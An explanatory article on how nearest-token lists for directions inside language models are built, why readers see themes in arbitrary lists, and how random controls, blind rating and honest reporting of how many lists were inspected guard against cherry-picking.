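# Testing whether a list of nearest tokens means anything: random directions, shuffled controls and blind rating

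## What a nearest-token list is

A nearest-token list is a short ranked list of the words and word pieces in a language model's vocabulary that lie closest to a chosen vector inside the model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network do, use these lists as a quick translation, since nobody can read a vector of 768 numbers. For example, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) gives the list *drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi* for one vector in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. That vector may well have to do with food and drink, but the same procedure returns a list for every vector, including vectors that have to do with nothing, so it helps to know how a list is produced before relying on it.

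### Tokens, embeddings and directions

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The full set of tokens is the model's *vocabulary*. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. WikiLM, a model that Geva and colleagues examined alongside GPT-2, uses only whole words, so its vocabulary is larger, at 267,744.

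For every token, the model stores a vector of $d$ numbers called the token's *embedding* ($d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2). These vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix. The model looks up the embedding of each incoming token, and its layers then change the vector at each position in the text, mostly by adding to it. After the last layer, an *unembedding matrix*, which also holds one vector per token, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final vector, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The higher the logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token as the next one.

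GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, while other models, such as Llama 3.1, use two. From here on, "embedding" means a token's vector in whichever matrix was used to make the list. That is usually the unembedding matrix, but anyone who publishes a list should specify which one they used.

A *direction* is a vector in this same $d$-dimensional space that a researcher takes to represent a concept or the effect of a model component. Many directions come directly from the model's weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and every transformer layer contains a feed-forward block. Geva and colleagues write the block's output as a weighted sum $m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + \dots$, where the *value vectors* $v_i$ are fixed after training and the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each of its 12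 layers, almost 37,000 in all, and one can make a nearest-token list for any of them.

The singular value decomposition is another source of directions. It splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size, each with a pair of unit vectors called singular vectors. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies it to feed-forward weight matrices. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies it to the unembedding matrix, which takes a few lines of code and doesn't require running the model. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their vectors into one another, so each vector may be rather arbitrary even if the plane they span is not.

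A difference of mean activations is instead computed from example texts. The researcher runs the model on texts that have some property, such as politeness, and on texts that lack it, and records the internal vector, or activation, at a chosen layer. The researcher then averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting direction depends on which texts were given which label.

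### Why anyone reads a vector through the vocabulary

Suppose a layer adds a vector $o$ to the running vector $x$. If the model stopped right there, the logit of a token $w$ with embedding $e_w$ would change by $e_w \cdot o$, because $e_w \cdot (x + o) = e_w \cdot x + e_w \cdot o$. For a value vector $v_i$ with weight $m_i$, the change is $m_i \, (e_w \cdot v_i)$. Since $e_w \cdot v_i$ does not depend on the input, it gives each token a fixed score. Sorting the vocabulary by this score shows which tokens the vector pushes up most whenever its weight is positive.

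A nearest-token list skips the later layers, which work on the sum. Researchers have long applied the same shortcut to whole activations, multiplying a vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix as though it came from the last layer. They call this the *logit lens*. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available models, and that even where it seems to work, layers at different depths may represent the same feature differently. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva therefore worked in the middle-to-late layers of Llama 3.1, where activations line up best with the unembedding matrix. A jumbled list from an early layer is weak evidence that a direction means nothing, because the direction may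 have a meaning that its nearest tokens don't show.

The list also depends on whether normalization is applied, a step that rescales the running vector between layers and again before the unembedding. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) leaves it out on the ground that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. That is nearly true, but GPT-2's version also subtracts a mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and both can change the direction somewhat. Geva and colleagues measured the effect by making the top-30 list for every GPT-2 value vector with and without normalization. On average, the two lists shared 64.5% of all the tokens that appeared in either, which works out at 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. A strong theme should therefore appear either way, but whether a faint one appears could depend on the choice.

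### From scores to a list

The recipe is short. Take the direction $v$, compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, sort the tokens from highest to lowest, and keep the first $k$. The score is one of two things:

$$\text{dot product: } e_w \cdot v = |e_w|\,|v| \cos\theta_w \qquad\qquad \text{cosine similarity: } \frac{e_w \cdot v}{|e_w|\,|v|} = \cos\theta_w$$

Here $|e_w|$ and $|v|$ are the lengths of the two vectors and $\theta_w$ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle. The dot product also depends on length, so at any given angle below 90°, a token with a longer embedding scores higher.

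An invented model with five tokens and two dimensions shows how much this can matter. Let the direction be $v = (1, 0)$.

| Token | Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | (2.4, 0.7) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| dog | (4, 3) | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| xqFoo | (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| tax | (−4, 3) | 5 | −4 | −0.80 |
| Tuesday | (−0.96, 0.28) | 1 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

For the same direction, ranking by cosine gives puppy, dog, xqFoo, tax, Tuesday, while ranking by dot product gives xqFoo, dog, puppy, Tuesday, tax. With $k = 2$, the cosine list is "puppy, dog", which seems to share a theme, and the dot-product list is "xqFoo, dog", which looks hard to interpret.

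If the direction is ten times as long, $v = (10, 0)$, the dot products become 60, 40, 24, −9.6 and −40, and their order stays the same. The cosines do not change, because the length of $v$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. In general, $|v|$ scales every token's dot product by the same positive factor, so only the orientation of a direction affects the order. The lengths $|e_w|$ differ from token to token, so they can reorder the list.

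Which score to use depends on the question. The model computes logits as dot products, so the dot product is the natural choice for studying how a component affects the output. Cosine similarity is suited to finding the tokens a direction most resembles.

The list stops at $k$ tokens because, as Dar and colleagues note, nobody can usefully read through 50,000 sorted tokens. They also found that in GPT-2 medium, the top entries represented the whole vector tolerably when tokens were scored by plain dot product, but badly when they were scored using a matrix inverse that looks more exact in theory. Geva and colleagues read the top 30, which is 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues ask a language model to describe the top 50.

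A printed list usually omits the scores and the rest of the vocabulary, so a list whose top ten tokens score far above everything else looks the same as one whose top ten barely beat the next thousand. Avrahamy and colleagues measure this difference with kurtosis, a statistic that (in the form they use) is zero for a bell curve and large when a few values lie far from the rest. They compared vectors that earlier researchers had singled out for encoding one clear concept with randomly sampled neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile of kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

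### What the lists contain

Real lists are messier than the tea and sushi example because they can include pieces of words. Geva and colleagues printed ten GPT-2 lists that they had picked by hand to steer the model away from toxic text, and one of them starts *transparency, disclosure, clearer, parency, iquette, humility*. *Parency* is the tail of "transparency", and *iquette* is presumably the tail of "etiquette". A tokenizer with a limited vocabulary keeps common pieces of words and builds rarer words from them. Each piece has its own embedding, so it can appear on the list just as a full word can, and the reader has to guess which word it came from. For example, another of the ten lists contains both *legal* and *leg*, and *leg* could be the limb or the start of "legislation".

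Near-duplicates are even more common. The ten tokens in one list cover about two ideas: *thank, THANK, thanks, thank, Thank, apologies, Thank, thanks, Thanks, apologise*. GPT-2's tokenizer distinguishes capital from small letters and counts the space before a word as part of the token, so "thank" with a space and "thank" without one are separate tokens that look identical in print. The words "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" are also separate tokens. Such variants occur in much the same contexts, so training tends to give them similar embeddings.

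Similar embeddings get similar scores from any direction. If the embeddings of dog and Dog differ by a vector $\delta$, their dot products with a direction of length 1 can differ by at most $|\delta|$. If we draw directions at random with no preferred orientation, the correlation between the two tokens' scores across draws equals the cosine between their embeddings. A meaningless direction that gives one token a high score will therefore probably give its near-duplicates high scores too, so a row of near-duplicates reflects the vocabulary more than the direction.

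Rare strings like xqFoo can also appear in a list. Some tokens hardly ever occur in the text that a model trains on, so their embeddings get little useful training. The worst cases are called *glitch tokens*. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of the GPT-2 tokens with very long unembedding vectors are rare, and that they include glitch tokens. Many of the 141 known glitch tokens never occur in a sample of nine billion tokens of web text. The dot product scales with vector length, so these strings can rank high without pointing very closely along the direction. The paper also finds that longer token vectors tend to have more negative dot products with a constant in the model's final step, which suggests that the model rarely outputs such tokens. A list made from the direction alone leaves out that constant, so its top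 entry can be a string that the model would almost never produce.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, but under-trained tokens can still appear in the list. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, argue that these tokens share a similar direction in the output embedding space, and they detect candidates by measuring how close each token is to the average vector of tokens known to be unused. A direction close to that shared one will have several under-trained tokens among its nearest neighbors. Avrahamy and colleagues had a related problem when they ran an automated search for directions with high kurtosis. The search often settled on glitch tokens, so they had to exclude the known ones from the start.

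### The other end of the direction

Sorting the vocabulary also gives a list of the lowest-scoring tokens. In the toy model, flipping $v$ to $(-1, 0)$ reverses both orders, so the cosine list starts with Tuesday and tax. Avrahamy and colleagues interpret the highest-scoring tokens for a neuron's output vector as the ones the neuron promotes and the lowest-scoring as the ones it suppresses.

Which end of the list to read depends on where the direction came from. In GPT-2, the weight $m_i$ on a value vector can be negative, in which case the vector promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list. Geva and colleagues found some negative weights even among the ten strongest contributions in a layer. WikiLM's activation function rules out negative weights, so the top is the natural end to read. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and depends on the software, because flipping both vectors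 of a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. The sign of a difference of means depends on which group the researcher subtracts from the other. In each case, a researcher who reads both ends has two lists and therefore two chances of finding something.

### How good would a meaningless list look?

A *theme* is any property that a reader says several tokens on a list share, such as a meaning, a point of grammar, a spelling or a type of name. The food-and-drink list has one. Every direction has a top 30, and families of tokens tend to rise and fall together, so some apparent theme will turn up even where nobody put one. *Chance coherence* is the degree to which this happens. To judge any published list, we therefore need to know how often a direction with no intended meaning would give a list that looks as good.

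To test whether the theme in a list means anything, readers can compare the list with a *control list*, made in the same way from a source that carries no intended meaning, such as a random vector or a difference of means computed after shuffling the labels. The original list is weak evidence if readers find a theme as clear as food and drink in every third control list, but strong evidence if they find one in only every five hundredth. Geva and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with random vectors, and their annotators found some concepts in the random lists too, though fewer.

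"In the same way" means with the same model, matrix, score, value of $k$ and end of the ranking. If the real list is ranked by cosine and the control by dot product, the control may look worse only because it contains the long rare strings.

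## Why readers find themes in arbitrary lists

Readers of a nearest-token list usually choose a theme after seeing the tokens. They notice a few that go together and name what those few share. An arbitrary list would rarely fit a theme chosen in advance, such as rivers, but when readers choose the theme afterward, the list only has to fit one of the many they would have accepted.

### From loose tokens to a theme

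A reader who hasn't ruled out any themes beforehand can find several in an arbitrary list, such as these ten invented tokens: *river, Tuesday, ment, bank, seven, Boston, walked, ism, current, purple*. One reader may decide the list is about rivers, because of *river*, *bank* and *current*, while another may think of bank accounts, because of *bank* and *current*. A reader could also choose capitalized proper names, because of *Tuesday* and *Boston*, or endings that form nouns, because of *ment* and *ism*.

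None of these themes covers more than three of the ten tokens. Readers have good reason to tolerate leftovers, because a direction with a real meaning can also have glitch tokens and word fragments among its neighbors. But this tolerance also makes it easier to find a theme in an arbitrary list, because the reader keeps the three tokens that fit and dismisses the other seven as noise.

Readers can also adjust a theme to fit more tokens. If the reader calls the theme "geography" instead of "rivers", *Boston* fits as well, and "a day out by the river" would also cover *Tuesday* and *walked*. Each change is reasonable enough, but the reader makes it only after seeing which tokens don't yet fit.

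### How often chance supplies four of a kind

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose we draw 30 tokens at random from the vocabulary, each draw independent of the others, and a category such as first names holds a share $p$ of the vocabulary. If $X$ is the number of tokens that come from the category, the chance of getting at least four is

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{30}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{30-i}.$$

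A category that holds 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1,000 tokens. In a random list of 30 tokens, the chances of drawing zero, one, two and three members of that category are 54.5%, 33.4%, 9.9% and 1.9%, which leaves about 0.3% for four or more. A researcher who named the category in advance and then found four members would have a result that chance is unlikely to explain.

A reader who would accept any of 200 such categories is in a different position. If the categories succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them supplies four tokens is about $0.9971^{200}$, or 56%. At least one category therefore does so about 44% of the time. The result is very sensitive to how strict the reader is:

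| Share of vocabulary per category | Tokens required out of 30 | Chance for one category | Chance for at least one of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 2% | 4 | 0.3% | 44% |
| 2% | 3 | 2.2% | 99% |
| 3% | 4 | 1.2% | 91% |
| 5% | 4 | 6% | over 99.9% |

If a reader accepts three tokens from one category as a theme instead of requiring four, the share of arbitrary lists in which they find a theme rises from less than half to almost all. Broadening every category from 2% to 3% of the vocabulary has nearly as large an effect. Even a reader with only one category in mind will find four tokens from it in about 6% of lists if it holds 5% of the vocabulary.

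The figure of 200 is an illustration, since nobody knows how many themes a given reader would accept. It implies that the average token belongs to four categories, which seems reasonable if categories based on spelling and grammar count. The categories would not be independent, because some, such as place names and capitalized words, would tend to fit the same lists. This overlap lowers the 44%. However the categories overlap, the chance of finding a theme is at most 200 times 0.29%, or 58%.

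The other assumption, that the tokens are drawn independently, matters more because it makes narrow themes almost impossible. A category of 100 tokens, such as a fairly full set of words for drinks, holds 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the chance that it supplies four of 30 independent draws is about one in 2.4 million. So the calculation explains why readers find broad themes, such as names or word endings, in arbitrary lists, but not why they would find a narrow one such as drinks. In real lists, however, tokens with similar embeddings get similar scores and tend to appear together, which makes narrow themes much more likely than the calculation implies, even when the direction means nothing.

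### Where a reading starts

The calculation is based on a reader who checks every category against every token, but people probably don't read that way. Hingmire, Li and colleagues studied how people read the output of topic models, which are programs that group words that tend to occur together in a large collection of texts. Each group, called a topic, is a ranked list of words with no explanation, so interpreting one is much like interpreting a nearest-token list.

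*Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 36 people each read five of 15 topics. Twelve people with experience of language processing read topics from research papers in that field, fourteen read topics from US Senate speeches of 2015–2017, and ten with experience of software design read topics from a programming forum. Each topic appeared as a column of 25 words, with the most probable at the top. The readers gave each topic a short label, rated their agreement with ten statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their answers, producing 180 explanations.

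One of the Senate topics began *freedom, religious, american, history, rights*, with *cuba* in 15th place, *war* in 17th and *cuban* in 25th. Half of its 14 readers mentioned religion in their labels. Others wrote "The cuban missile crisis in America", "American Greatness" or "Spanish-American War", and one wrote "Random". The readers' ratings agreed less on this topic than on any other, with a reliability of 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For a topic about student loans, it was 0.96. Hingmire and colleagues class the reliability as poor or moderate for eight of the 15 topics.

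They explain such differences by *anchoring and adjustment*, an idea from the psychology of judgment. Asked when George Washington left office, a person who doesn't know may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and add some years for the events in between. The starting point is the anchor, and the answer often stays too close to it. On this account, a reader of a topic forms a first idea from a few words that stand out, then interprets the remaining words to fit. The reader who chose "Religious Freedom in American Government" started from the top two words and doubted that *cuba* and *cuban* belonged. The one who chose "Spanish-American War" started from *cuban, america, war* and *freedom*, and the religious words seemed out of place. Both thought *freedom* supported their theme, but the first took it to mean freedom of worship and the second Cuban independence.

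Readers may take their anchor from the top of the list. One reader labeled a topic "Logical entailment" because it began with *logical, entailment*, and said they might have chosen "NLI" (natural language inference, a language-processing task) if that term had come first instead of 21st. But another reader of the same topic said the order made little difference, and in a different list the anchor was *cuban*, the last word. Familiarity can matter as much as position. A reader who knew little about grammatical parsing labeled the parsing topic "parser" because they had used the word.

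Anchors can also bring in ideas that are not on the list. The researchers had told the Senate readers when the speeches were given, yet some readers, taking part in 2024, explained a topic about Russia and its neighbors by the war then under way in Ukraine. Another reader labeled a topic containing *zika, ebola* and *abortion* "African Aid", although none of its 25 words names Africa. Hingmire and colleagues also point to an older paper by Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, which gives the label "Categorial Grammar" to the words *proof, formula, graph, logic, calculus, axioms, axiom, theorem, proofs, lambek*. The label may well be right, since Joachim Lambek devised a calculus for that kind of grammar, but without *lambek* there would be little reason to choose it.

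The ratings suggest that people also accept themes that cover only part of a list. For several topics, including those on logic, Zika and women's rights, readers agreed that the words had a connected meaning but also that the topic should be split. A researcher who asks readers only for a label will miss that they think the topic should be split.

The study is limited as evidence about arbitrary lists. All 15 topics came from models fitted to real texts, so the results don't show how often people would have found themes in random words. The study relied on readers' accounts of their own reasoning, and one researcher sorted all 180 explanations. Every reader saw the most probable words first, so the effect of a different order is unknown. Anchoring is therefore a plausible explanation for these labels, but it still needs an experimental test. Anyone who collects readings of token lists could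 run one with little extra work, by shuffling the tokens differently for each reader and seeing whether the labels change.

### Patterns in noise

Psychologists have tested directly whether people find things that aren't there, mostly with pictures. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, observers looked at white noise, which has no structure, and firmly believed they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smiling face in another. The researchers used reverse correlation, which relates an observer's answers to the random details of each picture, to reconstruct the shapes the observers had in mind. Because the noise contained no S, the reconstructed S must have come from the observers.

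*Connecting the dots* examined a similar question using random coin tosses and notes that people often find it hard to tell random sequences from ones that follow a rule. A short random sequence can contain a run of heads, just as a list of ten tokens can contain three words about rivers. These patterns are real, but it is a mistake to assume that something other than chance must have produced them.

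Some people are more likely than others to see patterns in noise. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, showed 278 students ten grainy pictures, six of which contained no object. The students knew that only some pictures had an object, and they rated each one from 1 (definitely none) to 6 (definitely one). Those who gave higher ratings to the empty pictures also tended to believe more in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 (a correlation of 0.21) and in the paranormal (0.14). Ratings of the pictures with real objects showed no such relation. Both correlations are weak, and the larger accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so choosing skeptical raters would probably do little to prevent false themes.

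*Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments supporting the claim that people see more patterns when they feel they lack control. The measures included seeing images in noise, perceiving false correlations in stock market information, and holding superstitions. In one experiment, according to Kellogg Insight's *Seeing Is Believing, Unless It Isn't*, everyone found about 95% of the images hidden in grainy pictures, but people who had just received random feedback on another task also "saw" images in 43% of the pictures that contained only dots.

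Later studies did not support this claim. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) describes seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy and paranormal beliefs, and the detection of other agents. Overall they showed no effect, and a Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis that there is none. When the researchers reran an earlier meta-analysis, they found strong signs of publication bias and a rather small effect. None of the seven experiments used images hidden in noise. *Rationality and perception* did use a pattern task, but people who felt a lack of control became more reluctant to report a pattern.

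The explanation that a loss of control makes people see more patterns failed to replicate, but the finding that people see patterns in noise doesn't depend on it. How many patterns they report also varies with the material. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, people who looked for houses in noise were more inclined to say "yes" than people who looked for faces, and the paper suggests this may be because the house pictures were more varied. If that is right, people could be especially likely to find false themes in token lists, since few collections are as varied as a model's vocabulary, although none of these studies tested people reading words.

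### Three words that may or may not belong together

The word-triad task is the closest laboratory equivalent to reading a token list. People see three words and judge whether a fourth word links them all. *Personality, Stress, and Intuition* gives *goat, pass, green* as an example of a linked triad (the fourth word is *mountain*) and *spoon, lion, ticket* as an example of an unlinked one.

Zander, Horr and colleagues (2015), in *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, gave the task to 25 German students in a brain scanner and analyzed the results of 19. They excluded four because of technical problems and two because they had called more than 80% of the triads incoherent and supplied no linking words. The students had four seconds to say whether a triad was incoherent, coherent with a link they couldn't name, or coherent with a link they knew at once.

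Participants called 48.8% of the incoherent triads coherent. For 11.6%, they claimed to know the linking word immediately, although the researchers had designed these triads to have none. One incoherent triad, in translation, is *cadet, capsule, boat*. A determined reader could link these words through the navy or through vehicles that carry a crew, which shows how hard it is to choose even three words that nobody can connect.

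The 48.8% figure does not apply directly to token lists. The students knew that some triads had an answer, two of their three options meant "coherent", and there was no penalty for a wrong guess. Fewer might have said "coherent" under other instructions. But readers of published token lists often also expect to find something and face no penalty for seeing a false theme.

In the same experiment, Zander and colleagues tried to make incoherent triads seem coherent by having students read a synonym of one of the three words before judging them. In a pilot, this worked on all seven participants, who called 84% of these triads coherent. In the scanner, students called 47.5% of them coherent, slightly below the rate for incoherent triads without the synonym. Zander and colleagues then selected the seven students out of 19 who seemed to show the effect and used only their brain scans for that part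 of the study, which they describe as preliminary. Some students call triads coherent more readily than others, so the selected seven might have had high rates without any priming.

However, people can sense a real connection before they can name it. The students judged 63.6% of the coherent triads to be coherent when they hadn't found the linking word, compared with 48.8% of the incoherent ones. This gap of nearly 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 19 students, and it is consistent with several earlier studies. When Zander and colleagues counted only the cases in which students said they did not know the link, the gap shrank to 7.5 points but remained statistically significant.

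A separate test with 25 other people suggests how a feeling of coherence arises. They read a triad such as *salt, deep, foam* for 1.3 seconds, then decided whether a string of letters was a word. When the string appeared almost immediately, they recognized the linking word, *sea*, faster than an unrelated word, with averages across the triads of 759 and 801 milliseconds. When it appeared after a delay of 1.2 seconds, they no longer recognized the linking word faster. Zander and colleagues conclude that the three words briefly activate their common associate in memory without any deliberate search, and that the feeling of coherence arises from this activation.

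Researchers disagree about how people get from sensing a link to naming it. *Intuition and Insight* describes two views. In one, the sense of coherence builds gradually until people can say what the link is. In the other, the first impression often misleads people, and they have to abandon it before they can find the solution. The first view favors trusting a vague sense that the tokens in a list belong together, while the second is a reason to suspect the first theme that comes to mind.

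Either way, the feeling is weak evidence. Students called 63.6% of unsolved coherent triads coherent, but also 48.8% of unsolved incoherent ones. If half of the triads had been coherent, that judgment would have raised the chance that a given one was coherent from 50% to about 57%. Claiming to know the link at once was stronger evidence. Students did so for 31.2% of coherent triads and 11.6% of incoherent ones, which would raise the chance to about 73%. Longer lists may make real themes easier to sense because they offer more tokens to compare, but they also make it easier to pick out a few tokens and ignore the rest.

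## Choosing which lists to test and publish

If a researcher looks through many lists and prints only the best few, the published table can look convincing even when every direction behind it is meaningless. *Cherry-picking* means that researchers select favorable lists to show without saying how many they examined. It doesn't require dishonesty, since a researcher explaining a method will naturally show the clearest examples.

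### Finding three good lists by chance

Suppose 20% of meaningless directions give a list that looks coherent. The true rate depends on the model and the reader, but 20% will do for an illustration. Someone who inspects 20 meaningless directions will then find four good lists on average, and the chance of finding at least three is

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{20}{i}\, 0.2^i \, 0.8^{20-i} \approx 79\%.$$

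A small table of three coherent lists would have been fairly strong evidence if the researcher had inspected only three directions, because the chance that all three looked coherent would have been 0.8%. To judge the table, a reader needs to know the *denominator*, the number of lists the researcher inspected.

| Lists inspected | Chance of at least three good ones, if 20% look coherent | The same, if 5% look coherent |
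|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 32% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 79% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 88% |

A stricter reader accepts fewer meaningless lists, but a model has so many directions that a long enough search can still find some that pass. The smallest GPT-2 has nearly 37,000 value vectors. If all of them were meaningless and only one in 1,000 gave a list good enough to print, a full search would still find about 37 such lists.

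### Choices that add to the count

If each end of a direction independently has a 20% chance of looking coherent, a researcher who reads both ends will find at least one coherent-looking end in 36% of directions. Reading both ends instead of one raises the chance of finding three or more such directions among 20 from 79% to 99%.

Trying more layers and components also increases the number of lists examined. A researcher who finds nothing in the value vectors of layer 3 may move on to layer 10, then to the attention heads, and report only the attention heads. There may be a good reason to prefer a later layer, but it protects against chance findings only if the researcher chooses the layer before reading the lists.

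The value of $k$ can change the apparent theme of a list. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* prints the top 15 tokens for one singular vector of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI: *pizzas, cups, cafes, tacos, blogs, buses, scooters, .todos, cargos, laptops, bags, casinos, carts, carpets, phones*. "Plural nouns" describes these 15 tokens much better than "eating out", the theme suggested by the first four.

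Deleting fragments can have a similar effect. The vector just before that one gives *taus, centres, gels, knots, ensembles, Müll, zwe, wedges, germs, kernels, Zwe, wegs, complexes, verts, Eins*. Nine of these are English plurals, and most of the other six are German words or pieces of them. A researcher who removed the six as tokenizer noise would be left with only English plurals. The paper leaves the awkward tokens in both lists, so readers can see how they differ.

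Some methods also give a different answer each time they run. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) shows five labels from five draws for one feature in the language model Apertus-8B. All five relate to names, but one is "Proper nouns, often capitalized, appearing at the beginning" and another is "Biographical information, often including names". The paper gives each label four scores, and on one of them, similarity, the labels range from −0.47 to 0.53. Each label comes first, or ties for first, on at least one score. A researcher who could choose the draw and the score after seeing the results could therefore present any of the five as the best.

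### Chosen and random lists in the same paper

Geva and colleagues selected lists in several ways, so their paper shows how much the method of selection matters. One table has six value vectors, three from GPT-2 and three from WikiLM, including the one for drinks. It shows four to nine tokens for each, although the paper's annotators read 30. The caption presents the vectors as examples, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them or where to cut off each list.

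For their main measurement, they instead drew ten vectors at random from every layer, 120 in total from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. In the GPT-2 sample, annotators linked 37% of the top-30 tokens to a concept, or about 11 tokens per list, far fewer than a reader would expect if they took the drinks list as typical. The paper rightly bases its claim that value vectors *often* express a concept on the random sample, and uses the table only to illustrate such concepts.

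The sample is better suited to describing a whole model than a single layer. If half of the 120 GPT-2 lists had some property, the margin of error for the whole model would be about 9 percentage points. For one layer, with ten lists, it would be about 30.

Even the paper's example of a completed annotation is flattering. It illustrates the process with all 30 tokens for one WikiLM vector, of which the annotator assigned 24 to "positions/directions" and three more to "naming". That is 90% of the list, compared with an average of 55% for WikiLM, so the example is a poor guide to how well annotation usually goes.

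The ten hand-picked lists for steering GPT-2 away from toxic text came from a 24-layer version of the model. Geva and colleagues searched its top-30 lists for words such as "safe" and "peace", then chose vectors whose tokens seemed coherent, which took under five minutes. That model has 98,304 value vectors, so its top-30 lists have about 2.9 million places, and each token in the vocabulary fills about 59 of them on average. The average would be the same if every vector were random, so a search for two words would bring up roughly a hundred lists to choose from even if the vectors meant nothing.

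So the fact that the ten lists look safe and polite is weak evidence about the vectors. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers raised the vectors' weights and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. It fell only to 52.7% when they used ten vectors drawn at random from those whose lists an automatic grader had rated as very low in toxicity. The hand-picked vectors evidently help reduce toxic text, and hand-picking was a sensible way to find them.

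It is less clear that the vectors work by promoting safety in particular. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text also rose from 21.7 to 25.3. A comparison with ten equally coherent vectors on an unrelated theme, such as food, would have shown how much of the drop in toxicity came from the safety theme.

### Singular vectors in 2026

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* has a clear rule for choosing directions. For each of three models, it takes the 30 singular vectors of the unembedding matrix with the largest singular values and reads the top 20 tokens for each vector. An appendix prints up to 15 tokens for each of the first 20 vectors in GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. This is much better than printing a handful of examples, because readers can see the lists that the main text does not discuss.

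The main text describes only eight of the 30 vectors for GPT-OSS-120B and six of the 30 for Gemma, and it quotes selected tokens from their lists. For one GPT-OSS vector, it reports "attribute and category nouns" and cites *Colours, Ages, Batteries, Bench, Arms*. The appendix shows that the top 15 also include *Dressing, Spill, Frequ, Favor, Perman* and *Stabil*. The most obvious feature that all 15 share is an initial capital letter. The text interprets another vector as combining authority with its subversion, based on tokens such as *auditor, evangel, imperson, vamp* and *sabot*. The appendix prints only the first 20 vectors and this one is number 26, so readers can't check what else was on its list.

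Other themes are still clear when every token is listed. The text describes one Gemma vector as adverbs of judgment, and the vector's 15 tokens include *Ironically, obviously, needlessly, conceivably, inevitably*, the fragment *mittedly* and the French *malheureusement* ("unfortunately").

Choosing the vectors with the largest singular values is a fair rule, but it doesn't give a typical sample. The 30 chosen are about 1% of GPT-OSS-120B's 2,880 singular vectors, and the paper finds that the leading vectors are more coherent than later ones. The paper also looks only at the highest-scoring tokens for each vector. Because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary, the lowest-scoring tokens are an equally legitimate choice, and including them would have given 30 more lists per model.

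The paper has no random or shuffled control either. It scores each list by the average cosine similarity between its tokens' embeddings, and the mean over 30 vectors is 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.39 for Gemma. Random directions might also score differently across these models. Without those scores, we can't tell how much of Gemma's 0.39 comes from its singular vectors and how much from how its token embeddings are arranged overall.

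For Qwen, the paper withholds the token lists on the grounds that several contain words unfit to print, and offers them to researchers on request. It still concludes that the model's training data made these words prominent. Thirty lists of 20 tokens contain 600 entries, so a few offensive words could appear by chance. The paper could have masked the words and still reported how many appeared in each list and how many appeared in lists from random directions.

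The abstract of *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* describes the pieces of the feed-forward matrices as interpretable, but doesn't mention how many pieces the researchers examined or whether they used a control. Abstracts often omit these details, but anyone who repeats the claim should include them.

A denominator can still mislead if it counts the wrong thing. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut weight matrices into blocks of columns and decompose each block separately. They test how much of a matrix's real output lies along each resulting direction, compare this with random directions, and report that all 182 matrices in Gemma-2-2B passed. They don't claim that the directions have readable themes. They call the tests pre-registered, meaning fixed in advance, but their program tries several block sizes and other settings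 for a matrix and keeps the best passing trial. The result of 182 out of 182 therefore means that every matrix passed with at least one setting, and it doesn't show how many settings were tried.

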